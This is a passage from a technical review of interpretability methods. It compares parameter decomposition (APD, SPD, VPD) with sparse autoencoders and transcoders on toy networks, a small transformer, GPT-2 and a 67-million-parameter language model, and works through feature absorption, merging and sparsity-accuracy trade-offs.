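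A network can meet the weaker condition and fail the stronger one. Suppose mechanism A multiplies one input by 2, mechanism B multiplies another by 3, and both results pass through a shared weight of 4. Removing B leaves the weights 2, 0 and 4, and removing A leaves 0, 3 and 4. Each is a working network, but adding their weights gives 2, 3 and 8, which counts the shared weight twice. Parameter decomposition would have to treat the shared weight as a third component, used by both mechanisms. The three-vector example fails even the weaker condition, because no weights correspond to removing one feature.

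The commenter on SPD thought that weight linearity conflicted with superposition. If the same weights take part in several computations, the components for those computations should add up to more than the weights. The reply distinguished variables from circuits. It said that superposition allows more features than a space has dimensions, but "There can't be more circuits than weights." In the theoretical constructions that inspired the method, circuits interfere with one another, but their weights "literally do sum" to the network's weights.

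Other toy networks satisfy the assumption trivially. In the toy model that Braun and colleagues decomposed, each feature arrives on its own coordinate, so the network uses a given column of the weight matrix only when the corresponding feature is active. The columns add up to the matrix without sharing entries, even though their directions overlap in the smaller space they write to. The assumption is harder to satisfy when features are already in superposition before they reach a matrix. It is also harder to satisfy for neurons with several inputs, because the inputs' effects depend on one another. It is still unknown whether trained language models store their circuits in weights that add up.

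The reply in the discussion also included a prediction that an MLP layer computing in superposition would build $W_{\text{in}}$ from many separate circuits but use $W_{\text{out}}$ largely as one linear map, because reading out each circuit's result separately would add a lot of noise. If so, a transcoder and a parameter decomposition would give different descriptions of the layer's output side even when both were working properly. The transcoder would list a separate decoder direction for each latent, while the parameter decomposition would return the subcomponents of one shared map.

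### Absorption can satisfy every requirement

Bushnaq and colleagues direct their argument at splitting. Absorption needs a separate calculation, and the one below is new, not a published result.

Take a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and a child feature, such as "short", that occurs only with its parent. Let $v_p$ and $v_c$ be their directions, each of length 1 and at right angles. A weight matrix reads the two features and writes $u_p$ and $u_c$:

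$$W = u_p v_p^\top + u_c v_c^\top .$$

The two terms are the natural decomposition, with one subcomponent for each feature. But the same matrix has another decomposition:

$$W = u_p (v_p - v_c)^\top + (u_p + u_c)\, v_c^\top .$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives an extra $-u_p v_c^\top$ from the first term and $+u_p v_c^\top$ from the second, which cancel. The first subcomponent now detects "starts with S, except for 'short'", and the second writes the outputs of both parent and child.

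When a token has only the parent feature, the input is $v_p$, so the first subcomponent writes $u_p$ and the second writes nothing. When a token has both features, the input is $v_p + v_c$, so the first subcomponent writes $(1-1)\,u_p = 0$ and the second writes the complete output, $u_p + u_c$. If the parent occurs on 10% of tokens and the child on 1%, average use is as follows.

| Token | Share of tokens | Natural pair needs | Absorbing pair needs |
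|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 9% | parent subcomponent | parent subcomponent |
| Parent and child | 1% | both | child subcomponent |
| Neither | 90% | none | none |
| Average in use | | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The absorbing pair therefore uses fewer subcomponents. Both pairs consist of rank-one matrices that sum exactly to $W$, so explanations combine correctly. The absorbing pair also passes the removal test, because a subcomponent that isn't needed on a token writes exactly zero there. Masking it doesn't change the output, whether VPD chooses the mask at random or adversarially.

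The frequency penalty doesn't discourage absorption either. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, the natural subcomponents are used 1,000 and 100 times, and the absorbing ones 900 and 100 times. The penalty is about 10,630 for the natural pair and 9,500 for the absorbing pair. The absorbing pair meets each requirement either as well as the natural pair or better.

If the matrix copies the features, so that $u_p = v_p$ and $u_c = v_c$, the absorbing pair has the same form as those Chanin and colleagues found in SAEs. They trained an SAE on four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space, each with a strength of exactly 1 whenever it was active. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature appeared only alongside the first, the first latent stopped firing on tokens that had both, and the second latent's decoder came to include the first feature's direction.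 They also proved that gradually moving the parent's direction into the child's latent keeps the reconstruction perfect and lowers the sparsity loss throughout. In VPD, a partial move helps only to the extent that it makes the parent subcomponent safer to remove.

The fixed strengths turn out to be important. Let the input be $a\,v_p + b\,v_c$. The absorbing pair writes

$$(a-b)\,u_p \;+\; b\,(u_p + u_c) ,$$

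which still adds up to the correct $a\,u_p + b\,u_c$. But the parent subcomponent no longer writes zero. If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, removing it leaves the parent's output at 1 instead of 3. VPD then has to count it as important on tokens with both features, average use rises to 0.11, and the advantage disappears. The natural pair does no better, though. It also uses 0.11, so varying strengths take away the reason to absorb without creating a reason not to.

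Absorption requires only a fixed ratio between the parent's and child's strengths. If the parent is always $k$ times as strong as the child when both are present, the subcomponents $u_p(v_p - k v_c)^\top$ and $(u_c + k u_p)v_c^\top$ absorb just as well as when the strengths are equal. Rescaling the whole activation vector, as transformers do before each layer, leaves the ratio unchanged. Chanin and colleagues found something similar in an SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. The latent for "short" had about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent for that letter, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount of that direction.

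When the ratio varies a little, the outcome depends on how VPD balances accuracy against sparsity. Suppose $a$ and $b$ both average 1 and vary independently by about 10%. Removing the parent subcomponent then changes the parent's output by about 14% on typical tokens with both features. If a change of that size barely affects later layers, absorption could still lower the total loss.

At fixed strengths, absorption reduces the average number of subcomponents needed whenever the child appears with the parent more often than without it. On a token with both features, the natural pair needs two subcomponents and the absorbing pair needs one. On a token with only the child, the natural pair needs one and the absorbing pair needs two, because the parent subcomponent has to cancel the unwanted $u_p$.

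### Merging, and the cost of preventing it

Parameter decomposition can also fail in the opposite way, by combining several mechanisms into one subcomponent. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) gives an example. Its network holds many small circuits but runs only one at a time. Gibson divides each layer's neurons into blocks and gives every circuit its own pair. The input includes labels for the running circuit's two blocks, and these labels switch off all the other neurons by putting a large negative bias on them. The data then alternates between the two blocks from layer to layer, without interference from other circuits.

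Bushnaq and colleagues describe a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers 21 neurons wide. The circuits fall into groups of eight that share the neurons they start from or the neurons they write to. Eight circuits that write the same vector $u$ but read $v_1, \dots, v_8$ add up to

$$u v_1^\top + \dots + u v_8^\top = u\,(v_1 + \dots + v_8)^\top ,$$

which is still a rank-one matrix. VPD could therefore describe the 64 circuits with eight subcomponents, each responding to eight unrelated things. Neither the importance penalty nor the masks count against this, so only the frequency penalty favours separating the circuits.

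When a subcomponent splits into $n$ equally common parts, the frequency penalty falls by about $\log_2 n$ for each use, or 3 for eight parts. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the penalty's formula mainly by trial and error, but they also justify it in terms of description length. An error in a frequently used subcomponent affects more tokens, so describing that subcomponent accurately enough takes more bits, and the number of bits grows with the logarithm of its frequency. They found that too weak a penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with too many unrelated roles.

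The penalty can't tell a group of unrelated circuits from one general mechanism with several kinds of input. Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE had two latents for words starting with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. Suppose a subcomponent $u v_L^\top$ reads "starts with L", and half of its inputs are $v_L + v_1$ and the other half $v_L + v_2$. Let all three directions have length 1 and be at right angles, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ occur only in L words. Then

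$$u v_L^\top = \tfrac12\, u\,(v_L + v_1 - v_2)^\top + \tfrac12\, u\,(v_L - v_1 + v_2)^\top .$$

On the first kind of input, the first part writes $u$ and the second writes nothing, and on the second kind they swap roles. The split satisfies the weight-sum and removal requirements, and each L word still needs one subcomponent. Over 1,000 L words, the split lowers the frequency penalty from about 9,970 to 8,970. This is feature splitting, and it scores better under VPD's objective.

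This kind of split works only under narrow conditions. If $v_1$ marks lowercase words in general, the two parts write $+\tfrac12 u$ and $-\tfrac12 u$ on a lowercase word starting with M. These outputs cancel only when both parts are present, so VPD would have to count both as important on a large share of all text. The strengths also have to keep a fixed ratio, as with absorption. Finally, each part must respond only to its own kind of input, so the inputs have to be linearly independent. A single read vector in a 768-dimensional space can therefore split into at most 768 such parts, far fewer than a lookup table of the training data would need. The definitions rule out unlimited splitting but still allow some, so the claim that VPD avoids splitting in principle is too strong.

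SAEs can lose detail through merging as well. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider families of features such as apple, banana and pear, in which every member has the same shared direction plus a direction of its own of length $\alpha$. When $k$ members are active together, an SAE can use $k$ latents and pay a sparsity penalty $\lambda$ for each, or it can use one "fruit" latent and accept a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper once

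$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and two active members, the threshold is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption, but distinguish it from the kind Chanin and colleagues describe. VPD faces a similar trade-off because it adds its prediction losses to its sparsity penalties, so representing small differences between related mechanisms may increase the penalties more than it reduces the losses.

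### From exact matrices to trained ones

These calculations assume that a decomposition meets the requirements exactly, but VPD's decomposition of a language model doesn't. With random masks, its KL divergence from the original model was about 0.24. An adversary raised the divergence to 0.83 with 20 optimisation steps and to 40 with 320 steps. The supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore can't be removed in every combination, and narrow subcomponents that the requirement should exclude could survive. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest checking the combinations that someone would plausibly remove when studying or editing the model.

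The absorption result shows that a decomposition with lower loss exists, but training may never find it. How much lower the loss can be depends on how closely the strengths of parent and child features vary together in a real model's activations, which the definitions don't specify.

Implementation details can affect splitting as much as definitions do. SPD sometimes split subcomponents when its importance penalty was too strong, even though it had the same weight-sum and removal requirements. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of this splitting to the function that computed causal importances, which let masks fall slightly below zero. The splitting largely disappeared after they changed the function to keep masks between 0 and 1.

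## Toy models whose true mechanisms are known

Training may not find a good decomposition even where the definitions allow one. Researchers can check this on small networks whose mechanisms they know in advance, and most of the early evidence for parameter decomposition comes from such tests. Anthropic has published a similar test for transcoders, with a less favorable result.

### Five features in two dimensions

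The simplest test uses the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, in the version with five features and two dimensions. A 2-by-5 matrix $W$ compresses the input $x$, the transpose of $W$ expands it again, and the network outputs

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where $b$ is a list of learned biases. Each feature is zero on 95% of inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. After training, the five columns of $W$ form a pentagon.

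Braun and colleagues argue that the columns are the network's mechanisms. When only the third feature is active, the network uses only the third column, so the correct component for that feature contains the third column and zeros elsewhere. Each of these matrices has rank one, and the five add up to $W$. Standard matrix factorizations, such as singular value decomposition, return at most two parts for a matrix of this shape, so they can't find all five.

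APD and SPD both found the true mechanisms. The table compares each true column with the learned component that matches it best. Direction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Size is the learned column's length divided by the true column's length.

| Model | APD direction | APD size | SPD direction | SPD size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
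| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra identity matrix | not recovered | not recovered | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra identity matrix | not recovered | not recovered | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's components point in the right direction but are up to 11% too short. They still add up to $W$, so the missing part of each column must be in the other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that the shrinkage occurs because APD's accuracy term conflicts with its penalty on complicated components, and that interference between the features worsens this conflict. SPD's rank-one subcomponents don't need that penalty, and they show almost no shrinkage.

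APD was also fragile. To get the five-in-two result, Braun and colleagues had to change how APD estimated each component's importance, and the change didn't help in their other experiments. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD needed less tuning and reached the same result from different random starts. They supplied 20 subcomponents for the five-in-two model, and training shrank the 15 unnecessary ones to almost nothing.

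### What an SAE or a transcoder should find there

Nobody seems to have published results from running both parameter decomposition and an SAE or transcoder on the same toy model. The APD and SPD papers argue about the activation methods without training any, and the comparisons in *Weights Read and Write Features* use pretrained language models. The closest experiment is in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which compares SAEs with transcoders on a network whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. The transcoder's average cosine similarity to the true vectors was 52.6% higher than the SAE's. Those vectors are weights of the network, so researchers could also use this network to evaluate a parameter decomposition.

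The equations for the five-in-two model imply that a transcoder trained to imitate $W$ should agree completely with SPD. The transcoder gets the five features on separate coordinates, so it can give each feature a latent that reads that feature's coordinate and writes the matching column of $W$. The inputs are never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, and multiplying each latent's decoder by its encoder gives exactly the five matrices that SPD found.

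An SAE trained on the two-dimensional vector in the middle has a harder job, because the features already overlap there. If it keeps only its largest latent, it can learn the five pentagon directions and identify any feature that is active alone. Pairs cause trouble. With the columns numbered around the pentagon and all the same length,

$$w_1 + w_3 = 0.618\,w_2 ,$$

so features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same vector as feature 2 at 62% strength. The SAE would report feature 2. The network has the same problem, and its output will include some of feature 2 unless the bias suppresses it. Parameter decomposition, by contrast, should mark the components for features 1 and 3 as important, since removing either changes the output, along with the component for feature 2, which produces the mistaken output. Two or more features are active on only about 2% of inputs, so average scores would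 barely register the disagreement.

The methods should differ more sharply on the inserted identity matrix. SPD finds two subcomponents there, whereas a transcoder, as in the three-vector example, has reason to learn at least five latents.

| Part of the model | SAE or transcoder (expected) | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| $W$, from five coordinates to two | transcoder: 5 latents | 5 subcomponents (found by SPD) |
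| The two-dimensional vector | SAE: 5 latents, unreliable on pairs | the write vectors of the same 5 |
| The inserted identity matrix | transcoder: 5 latents or more | 2 subcomponents (found by SPD) |

### More functions than neurons

Braun and colleagues built another toy model to study networks that compute more functions than they have neurons. Its input has 100 features, each usually zero and otherwise random between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix maps them into a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. An MLP layer with 50 ReLU neurons adds its output to the stream, and the transpose of the fixed matrix reads out the result. The target for each feature $x_i$ is $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. The stream already carries $x_i$, so the MLP apparently has to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

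The trained network spread each feature over several neurons and had a lower loss than the obvious strategy of giving 50 features a neuron each and ignoring the other 50. Braun and colleagues called the task "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should.

The researchers gave APD 130 components because some always died during training, and it learned one for each of the 100 functions. The components were somewhat too small again. The researchers also deleted half of the components at random. The output hardly changed when they kept the components for the active features, but the error rose sharply when they didn't. Some components also partly computed the function for a second feature, so deleting a supposedly unrelated component sometimes caused a large error.

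SPD separated the features more cleanly. It split $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 subcomponents, one per feature, although the matrix has rank 50 at most. When a single feature was active, only its own subcomponent of $W_{\text{in}}$ was important. The neurons each subcomponent used, and how much it used them, closely matched the original network.

The two methods decomposed $W_{\text{out}}$ differently. APD had found about 100 components, one per feature. SPD found 50 subcomponents, many of which were important regardless of which feature was active, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the subcomponents formed one large component. They had been unsure of the right answer beforehand, but now think APD's result was wrong because its setting for the number of components per batch was poorly chosen. SPD's result also fits the prediction that a layer computing in superposition would use $W_{\text{out}}$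 largely as a single map.

SPD's result also depended on a setting, the strength of the penalty on importance. When the penalty was too weak, several subcomponents of $W_{\text{in}}$ became important for the same feature. When it was too strong, $W_{\text{out}}$ broke into roughly one subcomponent per feature, much like APD's result. The importances also fell well below 1 and the output became inaccurate. Both of these problems can be detected without knowing the true mechanisms, but choosing the penalty is much easier when one knows that there should be 100 subcomponents.

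Other versions of the model divide the neurons among several layers. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, APD found components that used neurons in both, but more components covered two features than in the one-layer model. SPD assigned each of the 100 features its own part of the two $W_{\text{in}}$ matrices and treated the two $W_{\text{out}}$ matrices as one component of rank 50. The subcomponents contributed slightly too much, for reasons that Bushnaq and colleagues don't understand. With 51 neurons across three layers and 102 features, SPD again found the expected parts, whereas APD had not worked well with more than two layers. The results for both the two-layer and three-layer models varied with the random initialization.

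The researchers could group SPD's subcomponents across layers by hand in the toy models because they knew the task. Grouping them in a language model requires a clustering method.

### Does the model compute in superposition?

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the network's advantage over the obvious strategy came from an accident of the design. The 100 embedding vectors are random, so they aren't exactly at right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. Embedding the input and reading it out again therefore returns $(I-M)x$ instead of $x$, where $M$ is a matrix of small numbers that mixes each feature into the others. To reach the target, the MLP has to supply the difference:

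$$x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - (I - M)x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx .$$

The MLP computes both the ReLUs and the correction $Mx$. To separate the two, Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$ and varied $M$. Ignoring a feature adds an average squared error of $1/6$, so a network that ignores half of them has a loss of 0.0833 per feature. With $M$ set to zero and sparse inputs, the trained network's loss never fell below 0.0833. With a random $M$ it did, and it kept falling as $M$ grew, until the entries of $M$ reached a typical size of about 0.03.

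To test whether the mixing had only helped training find a clever solution that would also work without it, the researchers took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. Its loss went straight back to the level of the obvious strategy. The neurons mostly read and wrote within a 50-dimensional space determined by $M$. Weights calculated from $M$ alone also beat the obvious strategy, but they didn't do as well as the trained network, so part of its mechanism remains unexplained.

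This weakens the test but doesn't make it worthless. SPD still recovered 100 columns from a matrix of rank 50, and the columns match the network's weights. But researchers can misread what the parts do even when a decomposition matches the weights. Describing each column as the part that computes one ReLU leaves out the correction, which accounts for the low loss. The plots comparing neurons' contributions couldn't have revealed this omission, because they follow each feature only to its own output and the mixing runs from one feature to another.

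Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, used the same model to test a method that decomposes only the parts of a network needed for chosen inputs. When they chose three of the 100 features, the method returned exactly three mechanisms in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the whole model. This shows that the partial method agrees with the full one, but it doesn't establish what the 100 mechanisms are.

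Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repaired the model in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power gives large errors more weight, so ignoring half the features leads to a very high loss. The network learned all 100 features about equally well, and the obvious strategy's loss was about 28 times as high.

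The researchers also worked out the network's mechanism. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. No two sets overlap much, so the output matrix can separate the active feature from the others. When the researchers moved one feature's neuron values onto another feature's neurons, the network's top output was always the second feature. A network rebuilt from the sets and three numbers had a loss only 13% higher than the original's.

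Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test parameter decomposition on this network, which would also be a good test for transcoders. A transcoder with 100 latents, each reading one feature and writing a scaled-down copy of its ReLU, should reproduce the output closely when one feature is active. But it would not represent the shared neurons, which parameter decomposition ought to find in $W_{\text{in}}$.

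### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows a transcoder learning a mechanism that the original network doesn't have. The network takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, which needs two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On sparse random inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly these functions. Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned an extra latent of the form

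$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

which fires on $p$ and writes $p$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for instance, it reads $3 - 2 = 1$ on $p$ and writes the correct answer with a single latent, where the honest solution needs three. The latents for those three coordinates also rotated so that they no longer fired on $p$.

The network processes $p$ like any other input, so the extra latent describes a mechanism the network doesn't have. The rotated latents can also be wrong on other inputs. Suppose one has weights of 1, −½ and −½ on the three coordinates. Its activation is 0 on $p$, as intended, and 1 when the first coordinate is 1 and the others are 0. But its activation is ½ when the second coordinate is −1 and the others are 0, where it should be off. In Olah's experiments, how much the transcoder memorised depended on the product of how often $p$ appeared and how strongly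 training favoured sparse latents.

Olah's remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At $p$, the network's Jacobian is diagonal, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising latent makes all three outputs depend on all three inputs. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, which can be estimated cheaply by comparing their effects on random vectors:

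$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \rVert^2 .$$

The memorising latent disappeared, although the latents for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated. Olah warns that a transcoder could satisfy the penalty with latents that have large weights but are barely active. In a network with superposition, an exact match might not be desirable, because the Jacobian would include interference. The note is presented as preliminary. The penalty brings transcoders closer to parameter decomposition, since a ReLU layer's Jacobian is a sum of products of its input and output weights.

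Parameter decomposition isn't immune to the same temptation, as a short calculation that goes beyond the published results shows. Let $e_i$ read coordinate $i$ and let $u_i$ be what the network's first matrix writes to the neurons in response. For the first three coordinates, the matrix has at least two decompositions:

$$u_1e_1^\top + u_2e_2^\top + u_3e_3^\top = (u_1+u_2+u_3)\,e_1^\top + u_2(e_2-e_1)^\top + u_3(e_3-e_1)^\top .$$

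On $p$, the decomposition on the left needs three subcomponents, while the one on the right needs only its first because the other two read $1 - 1 = 0$ and write nothing. However, when only the first coordinate is active, the decomposition on the right needs three subcomponents instead of one. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, the decomposition on the right uses fewer subcomponents on average whenever each coordinate is active on less than about 5.6% of the other inputs. The decomposition on the right also satisfies the weight-sum and removal requirements exactly, as the absorbing pair does.

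However, the consequences are milder than for a transcoder, because only the division into parts is misleading. The parts on the right still add up to the true weights, so with all of them switched on, they give the right output for every input, including inputs that training never covered.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a computation because their latents can write to later layers. Suppose a network computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A cross-layer transcoder can use latents that read A and write B and C directly, which hides C's dependence on B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy network that computes Boolean functions. The transcoder replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits that gave the same behaviour.

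### An induction circuit, and two sentences in GPT-2

Each of these networks processes a single vector. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to a small transformer that has to move information between tokens. Its input is a random sequence in which a special token appears once at a random position and again at the end. The network has to predict the token that followed the first occurrence of the special token. It has two layers, each with a single attention head, and no MLPs.

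The expected solution is an induction circuit. In the first layer, the token after the special token attends to it and records what came before. In the second layer, the final token attends to the position with that record and copies the token there.

SPD's original importance networks process each position separately, so they can't account for the same token mattering in one place and not in another. Christensen and Smith added a small attention network so that importance could depend on the rest of the sequence. Alongside random masks, they also trained with the importances themselves as masks, a shortcut that VPD's designers later avoided.

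SPD found one subcomponent in each of the query, key and value matrices of the first layer, and one in each of the query and key matrices of the second. The second layer's value matrix had 11, of which about five were important at a time. This is reasonable because the matrix carries the identity of the copied token, which can be any of 128. The subcomponents were almost always important only at the positions where the two-step circuit needs them. The first layer's key subcomponent matched each token to the position after it. Removing the position information from the query reduced the attention that should have gone to the special token from 1.0 to 0.09.

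The decomposed network's predictions were almost identical to the original's, but its first-layer attention patterns differed, with an average KL divergence of 0.385 from the original's, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. Training scored only the prediction at the final token, so attention at irrelevant positions could probably change without affecting the score. Christensen and Smith also caution that the true mechanism is hard to establish even for a transformer this small, and their evidence comes mostly from deleting parts.

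The researchers then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using two sentences that it completes correctly, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD marked 96 subcomponents as active. Three of them, all in the first MLP layer, were each specific to part of one athlete's name: "obe" (the end of "Kobe"), "Bryant" and "Woods". Removing the matching directions from GPT-2's weights made it much less likely to predict that athlete's sport and had little effect on its prediction for the other athlete. For Bryant, the effect was largest when the researchers removed the "obe" and "Bryant" directions together. GPT-2 could still name Tiger Woods as golf's most famous athlete, so the edit affected only the link from athlete to sport.

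No one knows GPT-2's true mechanisms, so this experiment tests whether the parts are useful more than whether they are correct. Its two sentences also leave much of the decomposition undetermined. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that activations from a few prompts fill only a small part of activation space, and that subcomponents can point anywhere in the rest. When they decomposed a 12-layer language model using only "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", removing any of the subcomponents badly disrupted unrelated text. Bushnaq and colleagues note that nobody had tested SPD's decompositions against adversarially chosen removals.

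### What a match with the known answer is worth

In the toy model of superposition, Braun and colleagues use the same three criteria that guide APD's training to argue that the columns are the true mechanisms. A close match therefore shows that training can find the decomposition that best meets those criteria, which was far from certain given how fragile APD was, but not that the criteria are right. To test the criteria, researchers need mechanisms identified by other means, such as the neuron sets in the network trained on fourth-power error.

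The toy data also leave out the conditions under which the methods are most likely to fail. In the superposition and compressed computation models, every feature is independent of the others, varies in strength, and lies on or near its own coordinate. No feature appears only alongside another, so absorption has no advantage. Olah's experiment repeated a single input, and that alone caused a transcoder to learn the wrong mechanism.

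Other difficulties are almost untested. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has yet tried parameter decomposition on a network whose interference is known. Vigouroux and Sharkey worry that when a network has several redundant mechanisms for the same job, as real networks sometimes do, a decomposition could reproduce the output with some of them and miss the rest. They consider the question far from settled.

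Failures in toy models are easier to interpret than successes. A single transcoder that memorises is enough to show that transcoders can memorise. But SPD's success on small networks didn't guarantee that it would succeed on language models, where random masks turned out to be too weak a test.

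## Sparsity against accuracy on one small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model and compared how many parts VPD and transcoders each need to reproduce its predictions to a given accuracy.

### The model and its decomposition

The model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on about 52 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. About 39 million of the parameters store the vectors for the 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary, and VPD does not decompose these. The other 28 million make up 24 weight matrices. Each layer has four in attention and two in the MLP, but the MLP matrices are larger and hold two-thirds of these 28 million weights.

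VPD had room for 38,912 subcomponents, 9,728 in each layer. By the end of training, only about 10,000 were alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical token, 205 have an importance above zero, or between eight and nine per matrix.

| Layer | Subcomponents alive | In use per token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
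| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Bushnaq and colleagues measure accuracy by cross-entropy (CE) loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. The original model's loss is 2.71, and it rises to 2.94 when only the subcomponents of nonzero importance are switched on. The difference, 0.23, is the CE degradation. Because the scale is logarithmic, a rise of 0.23 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth, and a rise of 3 cuts it to about a twentieth of its original value.

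Raising the importance threshold leaves fewer subcomponents on and makes the predictions worse. Keeping only subcomponents with an importance above 0.1 gives a loss of 2.95, and raising the threshold to 0.5 gives 3.02. A single VPD decomposition can therefore provide several points on a curve of sparsity against accuracy, whereas researchers have to train a new transcoder for each point.

### Counting unlike parts

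An account that uses fewer parts is preferable only if the parts are about equally complicated, and these parts aren't. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) latent spans a whole MLP layer and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latent can span several, but a VPD subcomponent belongs to only one of a layer's two matrices.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways: the number of active parts per module, the number of parts that contribute to one MLP layer's output, and the total number of parameters in all the active parts. A module is one layer's dictionary in a transcoder and one weight matrix in VPD.

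The sizes follow from the model's dimensions. A PLT latent has an encoder and a decoder of 768 numbers each, 1,536 in total. A subcomponent of the MLP input matrix reads from 768 dimensions and writes to 3,072 neurons, so it has 3,840 numbers, as does a subcomponent of the output matrix. A first-layer CLT latent also has 3,840, from one encoder and four decoders, but a last-layer CLT latent has only one decoder, so it is the same size as a PLT latent.

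Suppose that every method had ten active parts per module. Across the four MLP layers, the other two counts would come out very differently.

| | PLT | CLT | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Active parts per module | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Active parts per MLP output | 10 | 25 on average | 20 |
| Total active parameters | 61,440 | 107,520 | 307,200 |

The CLT average is 25 because ten latents contribute to the first MLP output and forty to the last. VPD has five times as many active parameters as the PLTs, so it would have to use less than a fifth as many parts per module to have fewer.

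The counts also exclude all of the roughly 540 million parameters in the importance network, which VPD uses to determine which subcomponents are active. In a transcoder, the encoders determine which latents are active, and the parameter total includes the encoders of the active latents. A description of the model's behaviour at one token in terms of 205 subcomponents therefore does not include how those 205 were selected.

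### Transcoders trained in the usual way

Bart Bussmann, a co-author of the paper, trained the transcoders on 500 million tokens of the Pile. Both kinds had dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 latents, with an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active per token. They used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

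The main comparison used transcoders trained on the standard objective of matching the MLP layers' outputs. Bussmann replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the rise in loss. At a given sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder on all three measures of sparsity. Its lead on total active parameters is the most impressive because its components are much larger than a PLT's.

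VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, which gives it a clear advantage in a test that scores those predictions. A transcoder is trained to match an MLP layer's output, so it may use some of its latents on details that later layers ignore. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this arguably makes the comparison somewhat unfair.

Two of them had helped to measure the size of this advantage. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) trained some SAEs on GPT-2 small to rebuild activations and others to preserve the model's predictions. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs trained on predictions raised CE loss less than 45% as much. When the rise in CE loss was about 0.145, they needed 27.5 active latents per token, while the SAEs trained on activations needed 69.4. Both groups were SAEs, so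 changing the training objective was enough to produce this gap.

That study also found that training an SAE only on predictions left the activations in later layers much further from the original ones, so the model may have been reaching similar predictions by a different route. Adding a penalty on differences in the later layers removed most of this gap, and the SAE still needed only 36.8 latents per token.

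In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), a method with no learned dictionary also preserved the predictions of the language model Gemma 3 4B better than a transcoder did, although it matched the MLP layer's output less closely. The method kept only the most active of the layer's own neurons and passed their combined output through one trained linear map. That map was trained partly on the model's predictions, so the neurons had some of the same advantage as VPD.

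The VPD comparison lacks such a baseline and needs one. A layer's neurons already meet the requirement that the parts add up to the weights. In the 67-million-parameter model, each neuron reads 768 numbers and writes 768, so it is as small as a PLT latent. If a few dozen neurons and a linear map came close to VPD's accuracy on this model, learning subcomponents would need a justification other than sparsity.

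### Clean inputs and propagated errors

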